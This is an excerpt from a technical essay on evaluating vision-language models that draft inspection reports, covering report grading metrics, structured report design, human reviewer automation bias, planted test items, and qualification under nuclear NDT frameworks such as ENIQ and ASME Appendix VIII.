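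The quality check examined only the text, so it couldn't have caught the problem. A well-written description of the wrong bridge would pass both stages. In the first stage, simple rules rejected reports that were too short or repetitive, along with two missing files. In the second, another language model read the remaining 727 reports and accepted all of them.

In radiology, Corbière and colleagues found that a CT model called Merlin reported a hysterectomy in 86% of the cases where the radiologist's report described a prostate. They also scored a fixed report that listed only normal findings for every patient. In 38 of 41 tests of CT models, the model left significantly more serious errors than the fixed report did. Anyone testing an inspection model should include a similar baseline, such as "no cracks found" or the model's own most common report, because a model's reports add nothing if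 they score no better than the baseline.

Kaushik's system completes a report in 48 seconds. It labelled 14 of the 140 wafer maps as having no defect, but five of those did have one. Kaushik calls a missed defect the most safety-critical type of error and relies on the later severity step as a second check. But that step also receives the first label, so it may repeat the mistake.

The evidence on the written causes is thin. GPT-4o rated them in five cases for specificity, actionability, and consistency with the supplied evidence. None of these criteria tests whether the cause is correct. Adding machine logs and past cases raised the average from 2.74 to 3.6, but Kaushik wrote the logs for the test, and actionability scored only 2.4. The system also stores each finished case for use in later ones, so a wrong cause could become a precedent unless someone corrects it.

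### How similar wording hides a reversed finding

Text-similarity scores compare a draft with an expert's report. The older ones, such as BLEU, count shared words and phrases. All four words of "crack at rivet 7" also appear in "no crack at rivet 7", which means the opposite. "The seventh fastener has fractured" shares no words with either but means the same as the first.

Newer scores such as BERTScore convert words into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and compare those lists instead. This helps with synonyms but not much with reversals of meaning. In *ReEvalMed*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) made 400 altered copies of radiology reports, half with a dangerous error and half with a harmless change, and had clinicians check them. The table gives the average BERTScore out of 100.

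| Change to the report | Average BERTScore |
|---|---|
| Wrong location | 99.5 |
| Wrong size or distance | 99.1 |
| Reversed or altered negation | 97.7 |
| All dangerous errors | 97.3 |
| All harmless changes | 93.0 |

On average, the dangerous reports scored higher than the harmless ones, partly because Li and colleagues deliberately left less unchanged text around the harmless changes. But a report with a wrong location still scored 99.5, and real maintenance reports contain plenty of standard text, which would raise scores in the same way.

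The turbine-blade paper also reports a BLEU score of 0.41 against "expert-written reference reports". Elsewhere it states that no real image-report pairs exist for this field, so it is unclear where the references came from. Even with good references, the score wouldn't show how many reports gave the wrong urgency.

### Using a language model as the grader

A language model can recognise that "no crack" reverses "crack", so in principle it is a better grader, but results vary a great deal. GREEN, one such grader, gave the dangerous reports in Li and colleagues' test an average score of 74.3 and the harmless ones 74.8.

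Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, gave the same 400 pairs to eight language models and asked for a list of errors with their severity. Six of the eight flagged at least 94% of the dangerous reports. They also flagged many harmless ones:

| Grader | Dangerous reports flagged | Harmless reports accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, one step | 91.5% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, two steps | 98% | 51% |
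| GPT-5.1, one step | 98.5% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.1, two steps | 95% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, one step | 96.5% | 8% |

In the two-step version, the model first listed the differences and then judged each one separately. This made GPT-5.1 more tolerant of harmless changes and Claude Sonnet 4.5 less tolerant, so an operator can't assume that a sensible-looking prompt will improve a grader. These models are about a year old, and the figures may not apply to current ones.

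The test was also slightly generous, because a grader got credit for flagging anything in a dangerous report as serious, even if it missed the planted error.

Agreement between two language models isn't very reassuring either. Malikussaid and Gohar had Claude 3.5 Sonnet re-score 20 reports, and its scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.91. But if both graders received the same detector results, they would accept a report that repeated the detector's mistakes.

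Corbière and colleagues checked their grader more thoroughly by having three radiologists review 1,091 of its decisions on 60 cases. The radiologists confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted, but kept only 75 of the 100 it had called significant. Splitting the work into stages didn't improve overall agreement with experts compared with a single request for an error count, but it let the radiologists trace each decision to a particular pair of findings and correct it.

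An operator can test a grader in a similar way before using it:

1. Experts approve 60 reports, each with a list of the true flaws.
2. Someone makes two copies of each, one with a dangerous error and one with a harmless rewording. Both changes should be about the same length, so that the grader can't separate them by the amount of altered text.
3. The grader receives the true flaws and the altered copies in random order. It scores a success on a dangerous copy only if it identifies the planted error.
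4. Two experts independently grade a sample of the model's real drafts, claim by claim, and the operator compares the grader with each of them.

Catching all 60 planted errors supports a miss rate below 5%, as in the test on long cracks. The operator should freeze the grader's version too, since an update could change the scores even if the reports stay the same.

A formal trial may be simpler without an automatic grader. The model in the earlier worked example scored 84 hits. With eight claims in each report, an expert would have 672 claims to grade, which would take about 11 hours at a minute each. Automatic grading is more useful during development, when engineers may want to compare dozens of prompts.

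### Making reports easier to check

Much of the difficulty in grading comes from free text. If the model has to fill in fixed fields for rivet number, damage type and length, ordinary software can compare them with the known answers. The software can also reject a report of a crack at rivet 14 on a panel with 12 rivets. Fields also make repetition easy to spot. Yasuno extracted the structural part from each report, counted them, and found that every report named the main girder.

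Unusual damage may not fit the fields of a fixed form, so the form needs a space for remarks, and a person has to read them. Required fields can also lead the model to guess. If the form requires a cause, for example, the model will probably supply one, so "unknown" must be a permitted answer. It may be better to omit that field.

A marked region for every finding lets the reader go straight to the evidence. Models often draw these regions poorly, as the tests of AD-Copilot showed. Malikussaid and Gohar instead put the detector's coordinates in the prompt. The share of location statements that contradicted the marked flaws fell from 58% to 14%, with no extra training. The remaining 14% may include the detector's own errors, but some could come from the language model miscopying the coordinates. Software can avoid such copying errors by placing the detector's box directly in the report. The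 operator then has to train and maintain a detector, and a flaw that the system misses will have no box to draw attention to it.

Procedure numbers need to be checked against a database because readers are unlikely to notice a false one. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a study of AI answers about research papers, describes an answer that cited table 19 in a document with four tables. The experts rarely caught false citation details, and one noticed an error only because it was in the expert's own name.

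In the turbine-blade system, software looks up a procedure for each detected flaw and adds its text to the prompt. This raised the share of recommendations that an expert could trace to the procedure from 41% to 89% and reduced incorrect content from 18% to 4%. But a traceable recommendation may still be inappropriate, because the system searches by damage class alone. A small chip and a large bare patch in the coating would bring up the same procedure. With four classes, the system could use only four of the 42 procedures in its database, some of which are notional.

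A stricter design would choose the procedure from the type, place and size of the damage, and reject any procedure number that isn't in the current manual. Rejecting unknown numbers is easy and stops invented ones completely. Keeping the database up to date takes more work, but it matters because a withdrawn procedure is as dangerous as an invented one and looks more convincing.

Finally, the form needs a "could not be inspected" option for each rivet. Without it, a reader can't distinguish a sound rivet from one hidden by glare. Similarly, Kaushik's system still produces a partial report if one of its steps fails, but that report is useful only if it clearly marks what is missing.

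The entry must also depend on the photograph. Yasuno's system can return "No Score due to Low Quality Image", but one rule applies that label to any description of fewer than 98 tokens, even an accurate description of a clear photograph.

People also find it hard to decide whether a photograph is good enough. Perrault and colleagues had people judge whether images met written requirements, such as showing a dent square-on from about arm's length. Most individual raters agreed with the majority of the others on 76% to 92% of images. The best models did about as well as a single rater. An operator can make the decision more consistent by setting numerical limits on sharpness, viewing angle and pixels per millimetre, which ordinary software can often measure.

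Each photograph that the model reports as "could not be inspected" must be retaken. If that happens for 2% of 10,000 photographs and each retake needs five minutes, the crew will spend about 17 hours on retakes. Changing the prompt to reduce that figure, as supervisors may be tempted to do, would create a new version.

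## Designing human review that catches the model's errors

Under the sample requirement, a reviewer checks every crack the model reports before an engineer acts on it. The reviewer can remove false calls, correct a wrong crack length and perhaps notice a crack the model missed. But people who check a machine's work miss many of its errors and sometimes change correct answers. How much the review adds depends on what the reviewer sees, in what order and for how long.

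### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. In experiments, it appears as "poorer detection of system malfunctions under automation control compared with manual control" (Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, 2010). Automation bias means following a system's wrong advice, or overlooking something because the system didn't report it. The two overlap. A reviewer who stops opening photographs because the drafts are usually right is complacent, and will then overlook cracks the drafts leave out.

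According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they would for an engineer who reviews drafts between phone calls. A quiet desk helps, but it isn't a full remedy. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, cites earlier evidence that automation bias also affects people with only one task. The harder an answer is to check, the more likely people are to trust it when they shouldn't.

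Experience only partly protects reviewers from over-relying on an aid. *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016) describes a study of professional pilots in which the more experienced ones were less likely to notice what an aid had failed to report. It also describes an experiment in which volunteers flew a simulated flight with or without an imperfect aid. The detection rate was 59% with the aid and 97% without it, and 65% of the volunteers with the aid followed wrong advice despite evidence against it.

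### An aid with seven planted errors

Bertović's own experiments are closer to industrial inspection. They came after a risk analysis with experts from the companies that plan to store Sweden's and Finland's spent nuclear fuel. In *Assessing and Treating Risks in Mechanised NDT* (2018), she reports that the experts identified 90 ways the evaluation of inspection data could fail, and that too much trust in automation was among the causes. The experts also rated eddy current testing as less prone to human failure than other methods because they trusted its evaluation software.

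Bertović gave 70 trainee inspectors eddy current images of seven welds containing 36 real flaws. Each trainee also received a list of flaws, supposedly produced by software, and had to check it against the images. Bertović had planted seven errors in the list. She later excluded two trainees who had changed almost every flaw size in it.

| Error in the list | Number planted | Average number accepted |
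|---|---|---|
| Flaw left out | 3 | 1.75 |
| Wrong size | 2 | 0.97 |
| False alarm | 2 | 1.07 |

The average trainee accepted 3.79 of the seven errors, or 54%, and every trainee accepted at least one. They had just completed half an hour of training that covered what to do when the aid was wrong. Screen recordings of 44 trainees show that 57% zoomed in on every flaw and only 39% measured every one. Trainees who accepted two or three of the omissions had zoomed in and measured less often than the rest.

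The trainees also rejected good advice. About 71% changed at least one correct size, and 15% deleted at least one real flaw that the list had correctly included. Overall, their checking raised detection from 91% to 94% but lowered the share of correct sizes from 94% to 86%. Bertović suspects that some trainees misunderstood the sizing rule or made mistakes in the spreadsheet, so reviewers might make fewer of these errors with real software.

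The experiment had no group working without the aid, so the 54% is a fair measure of how many errors got past the check but not of how many the aid caused. Some of the three omitted flaws may have been hard to see, and the trainees might have missed them even without the aid.

Bertović told half the trainees that the software was "almost always correct" and the other half that it was "not always correct". This made no significant difference to how they rated the aid afterwards. The software's early and frequent errors may have mattered more than the instructions. A standing notice that drafts may contain mistakes is probably also a weak safeguard. A cautious temperament is not a safeguard either, since trainees who were less inclined to take risks accepted more of the four wrong sizes and false alarms (2.4 on average, against 1.7).

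### Why AI help raises some scores and lowers others

Other studies report large benefits. Kompanets and colleagues cite a case in which an inspector found 90% of cracks with computer assistance and 60% without. That case comes from Kim, Ruan and colleagues' *An Exploratory Study on Crack Detection in Concrete through Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), which tested six participants on printed pictures rather than an inspector on a real structure. The participants drove a small robot past pictures of cracked and sound concrete and counted the cracks on a video screen. Each had three minutes with plain video and three minutes with a detector's boxes drawn on it.

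Average accuracy rose from 60% to 90% with the boxes, and all six participants improved. If the boxes had made no difference, all six would improve by luck about once in 64 times, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is very uncertain. Participants reported only a total at the end of each trial, so a false call could cancel out a miss. They also had to steer and count at the same time, which is when boxes are likely to help most. Their ratings of mental demand fell from 7.8 to 3.2 out of 10, but frustration hardly changed, partly because of false alarms.

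The strongest evidence for AI help comes from breast screening in Sweden. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists supported by AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for the usual reading by two radiologists without it (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The software helped to sort the mammograms (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). According to the medical reference service epocrates, both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms.

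The gain is hard to interpret. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. If those are the cancers that the trial counted as missed, screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. The 1.4 extra detections per 1,000 women came with only about 0.2 fewer cancers between screenings. Many of the other extra detections may have been slow-growing cancers that the next screening would have found. Similarly, detecting an extra crack is most useful if the crack would have become dangerous before the next inspection.

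In an older mammography experiment, which Bertović also describes, Alberdi and colleagues gave experienced readers 60 mammograms, half of them showing cancer. The AI software correctly marked 10 of the 30 cancers, marked the wrong place on 11 and left nine unmarked. Readers using the software found significantly fewer of the 20 cancers it had mismarked or left unmarked than other readers did without it.

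These results can all be right, because the average depends on how many flaws the aid misses. Suppose a reader finds 60% of flaws alone. With an aid, the reader finds 95% of the flaws the aid marks but only 40% of those it doesn't. If the aid marks 90% of flaws, the reader's total rises to about 90%. If it marks a third of them, as in the older experiment, the total falls to 58%. The Swedish trial compared two complete ways of screening, so its main results don't show how often radiologists found a cancer that the software had rated as low risk. For any trial of assisted review, an approver should ask for separate detection rates for the flaws the model reported and the flaws it missed.

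### What review does to the detection rate

Three rates determine how well a model and a reviewer do together. Let *m* be the share of flaws the model finds, *r* the share of its misses that the reviewer finds, and *d* the share of its true findings that the reviewer dismisses. The joint detection rate is

*m*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *m*)*r*

The table uses a model that finds 90% of flaws.

| Reviewer | *r* | *d* | Joint detection |
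|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 60% alone, with misses independent of the model's | 60% | 0% | 96% |
| Performs like Bertović's trainees | 42% | 1% | 93% |
| Relies heavily on the draft and dismisses some true findings | 20% | 5% | 87.5% |
| Sees only the photographs with a reported flaw | 0% | 5% | 85.5% |

It is doubtful that the reviewer's errors are independent of the model's, just as it is doubtful that errors in repeated inspections are independent of each other. A reviewer who reads "no cracks found" in the model's draft also has less reason to look.

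In the last two rows, the model would have detected more flaws without the reviewer. Review raises detection only if (1 − *m*)*r* is greater than *md*. For a model that finds 90% of flaws, *r* has to be more than nine times *d*, so a reviewer who dismisses 5% of true findings must recover more than 45% of the misses. For a model that finds 98%, *r* has to be more than 49 times *d*, so a reviewer who dismisses 5% of true findings would lower detection even if they caught every miss.

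The last row describes the sample requirement if each reported photograph shows only one crack. Reviewers can then only remove reports, whether true or false. In the earlier example, the model's a90 was 0.85 inch. If reviewers dismiss 5% of true reports regardless of crack length, the model has to find 94.7% of cracks for the model and reviewers together to find 90%. The a90 of the whole inspection then rises to 1.09 inches, which is over the 1-inch limit even before any allowance for chance.

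The approver should therefore test the reviewers along with the model. The sealed trial in the example produced 84 true reports and 9 false ones on the randomly chosen photographs. A reviewer could check those 93 in under five hours, but would soon learn that nearly every report was right. Only about 31% of reports would be true at the false-call rate and prevalence in the sample requirement. To match that percentage, the tester would need to add about 180 false reports, perhaps from the difficult photographs and from earlier versions of the prompt. Each reviewer would then need about 13 hours to check the full set.

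### Asking a second person

The operator can protect true findings by requiring two people to agree before dismissing a report. If each person wrongly dismisses 5% of true reports, and their errors are independent, both will wrongly dismiss only 0.25%. In the running example of 10,000 photographs, the model makes 198 false reports, so a second review of every dismissal takes about ten hours at three minutes each.

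Real errors won't be fully independent, and a second person may also affect how hard the first one works. People sometimes make less effort because others share the task, which psychologists call social loafing. Bertović expected to find this among inspectors but did not. In her first experiment, people evaluated ultrasonic images both alone and as the first of two inspectors. Knowing that someone would repeat the work made no difference to how many flaws they found.

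In a second experiment, 55 people, most of them trainees, checked results that they believed came from a colleague. The results contained 13 errors: three misses, eight sizing errors and two false alarms. Bertović told some of the checkers that the colleague had years of experience, and expected them to check less carefully. They did no worse than the others. Overall, the checkers had fewer misses and false alarms than the supposed colleague, but just as many sizing errors.

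The result doesn't rule out loafing when the first inspector is good, because about a third of the colleague's work was wrong and only five checkers rated the colleague's performance above their own. Earlier studies by Manzey and colleagues and by Marold did find signs of loafing among people who thought a partner was doing the same task in parallel. In a 1986 survey that Bertović cites, 66% of inspectors thought they were unlikely to find a flaw that another inspector had missed, and that expectation may lead them to look less carefully.

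Bertović recommends that the second person should know neither who did the first inspection nor what they decided. For drafted reports, the software can mix dismissed reports with some that nobody has reviewed and show both in the same form. She also recommends giving people feedback on their individual results. A supervisor's signature on a finished report may satisfy a legal duty of oversight, but it is a much weaker check because the supervisor hasn't examined the images and so won't notice a missed crack.

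### Choosing which photographs people see

*Human-machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis* (Tunukovic, McKnight and colleagues, 2025) sets out five levels of automation for analysing ultrasonic scans of carbon-fibre parts. Its ratings of risk and workload are judgements, not measurements.

| Level | What the person does | Risk | Human workload |
|---|---|---|---|
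| 0 | Analyses everything alone | Depends on the operator | Very high |
| 1 | Analyses everything, with the model's suggestions | Low | Very high |
| 2 | Decides where the model has low confidence or two models disagree | Medium | Medium |
| 3 | Supervises while a third model settles disagreements | High | Low |
| 4 | Nothing | Very high | None |

Level 2's apparent efficiency depends on the models making different mistakes. Suppose two models each miss 10 of 100 flaws, including six that both miss. They disagree about the eight flaws that only one of them misses, and a perfect reviewer would settle all eight correctly. The six that both miss never reach the reviewer, so detection can't exceed 94%. The disappointing majority vote of 26 models suggests that VLMs are quite likely to share errors.

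An operator with one model has four main choices for human review. The next table applies them to 10,000 photographs, 100 of which show a crack. The model finds 90 of the cracks and wrongly flags 2% of the sound photographs. A reviewer takes one minute to read a photograph and three minutes to check a report, and dismisses 1% of true findings. The reviewer recovers 60% of the model's misses when reading without the model's draft, and 42% after seeing the draft.

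| What the reviewer reads | Cracks found | Hours | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the reported photographs | 89 | 14 | Nobody sees the model's misses |
| The reported photographs and a random 10% of the others | 90 | 31 | The sample contains few misses |
| Every photograph, after seeing the draft | 93 | 176 | The draft steers the reviewer |
| Every photograph, before seeing the draft | At most 95 | 181 | The reviewer tires, or withdraws a correct finding |

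The recovery rates come from other tasks, so the table illustrates the trade-off but doesn't predict results. It suggests that review works better when the reviewer reads the photographs before the model's draft rather than after it, though this takes about five more hours. The software should lock the reviewer's findings before it shows the draft, and any crack reported by either the reviewer or the model should go forward for checking. Without the lock, a busy reviewer can leave the form blank, open the draft and copy it. Reading the photographs first doesn't remove the effect of low prevalence, because the reviewer still searches about a hundred photographs for each crack.

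Both ways of reading everything are expensive. Reading first takes about 167 more hours than checking reports alone and finds six more cracks, or one for every 28 extra hours. An operator might get more for the same money by flying the drone closer or inspecting more often.

Reviewing a random sample of images takes less work than reviewing them all, and physicists at CERN use a similar method to inspect silicon sensors for a particle detector. *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (Grönroos, Pierini and Chernyavskaya, 2023) describes a neural network that selects suspicious microscope images for a person to check. The system also adds 10% of the normal images to the queue, because inspectors would otherwise tend to accept all the network's selections.

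In a test on 5,030 images, the network flagged about 745 for inspectors to review, of which 62% showed a real scratch, dust particle or other anomaly. It missed 12 of about 472 anomalous images. If the inspectors also received a random tenth of the images that the network had passed, their queue would grow by about 430 images and only 39% of it would show an anomaly. An inspector who agreed that every image was anomalous would then be wrong 61% of the time, up from 38%. The sample would help keep inspectors alert and could reveal a large problem, but it would contain only about one of the 12 missed images on average, and none 28% of the time.

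An operator can catch more of the missed cracks by choosing the extra photographs according to risk. Suppose a tenth of the photographs show known trouble spots where half of the cracks occur. Reviewing those would take about 16 hours, the same as the random sample. They would include about five of the model's ten misses, and a reviewer who found 60% of those would catch three. The operator still needs to have some random photographs reviewed, because cracks also form in unexpected places.

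### Planting known flaws in the queue

An operator can plant photographs of known cracks among the real work. Unlike the normal images at CERN, these are test items with known answers. The results show how often reviewers catch an error and how often they dismiss a true finding, the two rates required for the joint calculation. Reviewers also see cracks more often, and the software can give them feedback within seconds. In the ultrasonic training study described earlier, most trainees who got such feedback improved.

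The planted items must resemble the drafts that reviewers normally see. If reviewers see only photographs in which the model reported a crack, a draft reading "no cracks found" would look out of place. Suitable items for that review include a correct draft that the reviewer should accept, a draft that identifies one crack but omits another, and a draft that gives the wrong crack length.

Where reviewers read everything, the best test items are photographs that the model actually got wrong. The worked trial provides 36 cracks that the model missed, each with its original draft. Only four were about 0.8 inch or longer, so to test reviewers on longer cracks, the operator would have to delete true findings from some drafts, much as Bertović planted omissions in her list.

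A reviewer can check thirty planted items in about an hour and a half, but that gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. As in the test on long cracks, showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 items with no errors, which most operators would have to spread over several weeks.

Planted errors may also work better near the start of a session. In Bertović's study, trainees who caught one of the aid's errors early went on to accept 2.9 of its seven errors on average, compared with 4.1 for those who caught their first error later. This doesn't prove that catching an error early makes people more careful, because careful people tend to catch errors sooner. But placing a planted error early takes no extra work.

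Planting test items among real ones fails if reviewers can recognise the planted items, for example by an old aircraft number or a different camera. They may then work carefully on the tests and carelessly on everything else. Worse, a reviewer may take a real crack for a test and not follow it up. Reviewers should treat every item as real, while the software keeps the list of planted items and withdraws them before they become work orders. Someone should check that list regularly, since a mistake in it could cause the software to withdraw a real report.

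### Confidence, explanations and time

Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment complained that the system did not show its confidence clearly, although each box carried a score. Kim and colleagues propose confidence bars and heat maps but didn't test them in the experiment. A reliable confidence figure would help reviewers decide where to spend time. But a VLM's stated confidence may not be reliable, and "98% certain" beside a wrong finding gives the reviewer a reason not to check it.

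The software should hide the model's confidence figure until the reviewer has recorded a decision, unless the operator has already checked the figure against known cracks. The drawback is that reviewers spend as long on easy reports as on hard ones. The operator can still use the hidden figure, for example to send low-confidence reports to a second reviewer. But if only those reports get a second review, reviewers will soon work out that a second review means the model's confidence was low.

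Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often make a system more acceptable to its users without making decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced staff who know little about AI. A VLM can easily produce an explanation such as "A dark line with rust staining runs from rivet 7", which sounds like evidence, but the reviewer still has to find the line in the photograph.

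Spending more effort on verification reduces complacency, according to Romeo and Conti, so the software should require some effort. It could open a full-resolution close-up of each reported crack and have the reviewer mark both ends before it shows the model's length measurement. That adds perhaps 20 seconds to each report. If the reviewer's and model's measurements differ by more than the tolerance, a technician should measure the crack on the aircraft. Letting the reviewer overwrite the model's figure would repeat the problem in Bertović's experiment, where checking made the size measurements less accurate.

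The evidence for limiting session length is less direct, and comes mainly from the drop after the first half hour of the clock experiment. Half-hour sessions are a reasonable starting point. The 14 hours of review in the example would fill 29 of them, and a ten-minute break after each would add about five hours. The operator can then compare results on planted items from the beginning and end of sessions, and lengthen the sessions if the results don't differ. Reviewers should have no other duties during a session. The limit should be on time, not the number of drafts, because a reviewer can meet a quota by spending less time on each photograph.

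## Qualifying the model, the procedure and the people

Once an operator has a trial result, graded drafts and a way of reviewing them, someone must decide whether the evidence is good enough to rely on. Industry has two established ways of making that decision. Personnel certification requires an inspector to complete training, supervised work and examinations. Qualification tests whether a whole inspection system (equipment, procedure and people) can meet a stated requirement. Only qualification can cover a VLM, and some parts of the existing guidance suit a VLM better than others.

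### What an inspector's certificate proves

ISO 9712 is the international standard for certifying people who do nondestructive testing. Candidates complete a minimum number of training hours in a method such as ultrasonic testing, work under supervision for a set period, pass an eyesight check and take written and practical examinations. An independent body then certifies them at one of three levels. Level 1 inspectors follow instructions, Level 2 inspectors can interpret results, and Level 3 inspectors are responsible for procedures. Aerospace companies mostly use NAS 410 in the United States and EN 4179 in Europe. Their requirements are similar, but employers certify their own staff.

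The certificate proves that someone has learned a method and can apply it acceptably to examination specimens. It doesn't give the person's probability of detection, because a practical examination can include only a few flaws. If it contains five and the candidate must find them all, a person who finds 80% of such flaws would pass about one time in three. The specimens may also look nothing like the part the inspector will examine at work.

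The eyesight checks and months of supervised work used to qualify human inspectors do not apply to a VLM. It could probably pass the written exams because it has trained on a great deal of technical text, but passing would not be evidence that it can find a crack in a photograph.

### How the nuclear industry came to demand proof

*The Technical Basis Supporting ASME Code, Section XI, Appendix VIII* (Doctor, Cumblidge and colleagues, 2013) explains why American nuclear plants stopped relying on detailed written rules for ultrasonic inspection. Inspectors who followed the rules missed defects in pipes and pressure vessels. Trials in which several teams examined the same specimens confirmed the problem. After a meeting between the regulator and industry in October 1984, a group of experts began to write rules based on demonstrated performance.

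The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published Appendix VIII to Section XI of its code in 1989. The appendix requires a demonstration that inspectors, procedures and equipment can find and size flaws in specimens that imitate real components. The research institute EPRI runs the qualification programme for US utilities. It has more than 700 specimens and has carried out over 20,000 qualifications, according to EPRI Journal's *Building the Future of Nuclear Inspections on a Powerful Legacy* (2026).

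A pass is better evidence of detection than a personal certificate, because the specimens resemble the real job and the candidate doesn't know where the flaws are. But it is still a yes-or-no result from a limited number of flaws. If the candidate finds all ten flaws in a trial, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true detection rate is above 74%.

### The four steps of an ENIQ qualification

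European nuclear plants deal with this shortage of flaws by adding a written argument to the trial. ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), now in its fifth issue, describes the method, which isn't a binding standard and also suits factories and non-nuclear equipment. Routine inspections may not need qualification, but ENIQ suggests considering it where poor inspection would be dangerous or expensive, or where the technique is difficult or new.

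The process begins with the input information, in which the plant operator describes the component, the flaws to find, the detection rate, any limit on false calls, the tolerances for size and position, and the time available. The sample requirement for the aircraft skin already contains most of this.

The flaws can be specific, if inspectors have already found such damage and it may occur on similar parts, or postulated, if engineers expect it from experience elsewhere. If nobody can specify the types and positions of the flaws, ENIQ considers qualification impossible. An operator can therefore seek qualification for a VLM to find fatigue cracks at rivet holes, but not for its ability to report damage that nobody listed, which is one of its main attractions. The model may still report other damage, as long as nobody relies on it to do so.

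The next step is the technical justification, the written case that the system will meet its requirement. ENIQ's *Strategy and Recommended Contents for Technical Justifications* (2010), since replaced by a 2018 issue, gives a sample claim that an ultrasonic procedure will reliably find fatigue cracks larger than 5 mm high and 15 mm long, tilted by no more than 5 degrees, in stainless-steel pipes 100 to 200 mm across with walls 20 to 60 mm thick. Each limit in the claim needs evidence from physics, mathematical models, experiments or past inspections.

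The justification allows a small trial to support a broad claim. If physics shows that a crack reflects less sound as it tilts, and the procedure finds cracks at the greatest permitted tilt, the assessor can reasonably expect it to find less tilted ones too. The assessor can then choose test specimens that mostly represent the hardest cases. The justification must also state the essential parameters (the conditions that significantly affect the result) and the permitted range of each. For drone photographs, these would include camera distance and lighting.

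For the practical trials that follow, ENIQ recommends testing the procedure and equipment separately from the people, so that a failure shows where the weakness is. The procedure normally goes through an open trial, in which the team may know about the flaws but must explain every result in detail. The people then take a blind trial, under continuous supervision, on specimens whose flaws they don't know. Specimens used for practice can't be used again in the blind trial.

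Finally, a qualification body assesses the evidence. It can be an outside organisation, an independent department of the operator, or a panel convened for one inspection. If the system falls short, everyone involved can agree to change the requirement, or the certificate can limit approval, for example to detecting flaws but not sizing them.

The model in the worked example missed its limit, so the operator could relax the limit and inspect more often. The body should compare the new limit with the a90/95 of the model and reviewers together, not of the model alone.

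A certificate for a procedure or equipment can last indefinitely if nothing relevant changes, while ENIQ recommends a time limit on certificates for people. Where the law requires qualification, the regulator must still approve the inspection, with the certificate as supporting evidence.

### What changes for machine learning

In Recommended Practice 13, ENIQ keeps this structure but expects the justification for a neural network to rely more on experiments, because nobody can derive the network's criteria from the physics of sound. The network learns them from examples, whereas in an ordinary ultrasonic procedure an engineer can explain why a signal above a certain height counts as a crack.

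The developer needs three separate datasets for training the model, checking it during development, and measuring its final performance. The justification must describe the data well enough for an assessor to judge whether they cover the required flaws, include realistic material without flaws, and avoid harmful bias. It must also explain the choice of algorithm and the ways it might fail.

Separate data are the main protection against overfitting, in which a model performs well on the examples used to develop it but badly on new ones. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis* (Elen, Prowant and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from US national laboratories, which trained networks on ultrasonic images of saw cuts in a steel plate. In a test on a pipe section with seven flaws, a network flagged 262 of the 270 images that showed a flaw and made no false calls. Another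 pipe section had three flaws, all thermal fatigue cracks, and a network missed them in all 128 images that showed one. Its accuracy was still 73%, because it correctly cleared the 352 images without flaws.

A qualification based only on the first pipe would have approved a system that was useless on the second. ENIQ recommends testing on types of flaw that were rare in the training data, since these may be hardest for a model even if a person finds them easy. It also replaces the separate open and blind trials with a single blind one, because the person operating the software has less influence on the result. The trial can include flaws below the required size to show how much margin the system has.

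The software version must be frozen. ENIQ's guidance doesn't cover continuous learning in detail, but it describes one possible arrangement for suppliers who want the model to keep learning. The qualified version does the inspections while a second version learns from the new data. Nobody may use the second version's results until it has been qualified.

A system at the Ringhals nuclear plant in Sweden has completed this process. It screens ultrasonic data from the places where tubes pass through the steel lid of the reactor. Trueflaw's *Nuclear Industry First AI Powered Ultrasonic Inspection in Ringhals, Sweden* (2025) names the Finnish company Trueflaw and EPRI as developers, and the Swedish Qualification Centre as the body that issued the qualification. (Trueflaw's chief executive, Iikka Virkkunen, led the ultrasonic studies described earlier.)

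EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) describes a blind trial in which the model had to find every flaw before any analyst could take part. The analysts then received the areas the model had marked, with access to the rest of the data, and all of them passed. This procedure is stricter than testing only the combined result, because a good analyst can't compensate for a flaw the model missed. The article doesn't give the number of flaws, so the 100% result can't be used to calculate a confidence bound.

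During the real inspection, the Ringhals analysts at first checked all the data themselves. Within several days they were confident that the model wasn't missing anything, and at the next shutdown the plant relied on it from the start. A few days without a visible miss is weak evidence when flaws are this rare. The blind trial and the technical justification are much better reasons to trust the system.

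### Applying the process to a VLM

The fifth issue of the ENIQ methodology lists only one guidance document on machine learning, Recommended Practice 13. Its advice on qualification concentrates on supervised models, which learn from labelled examples, and assumes that the developer knows the training data and that the same input gives consistent results. An operator who rents a general VLM through a supplier's website may have no assurance of either.

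The table compares what ENIQ expects with what such an operator could provide. The substitutes are proposals, not accepted practice.

| What ENIQ expects | Difficulty with a hosted VLM | Possible substitute | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the training data | The supplier may not disclose it | A written statement from the supplier, and a trial on new, unpublished photographs | Which kinds of flaw were rare or absent in training |
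| Separate data for training, development and qualification | The operator controls only the last two | Separate development photographs, sealed trial and sealed reserve | Whether the model trained on very similar images |
| An account of how the algorithm might fail | The supplier may keep the design secret | Tests with mirrored and blank photographs, swapped images and reworded prompts | Failures that nobody thought to test |
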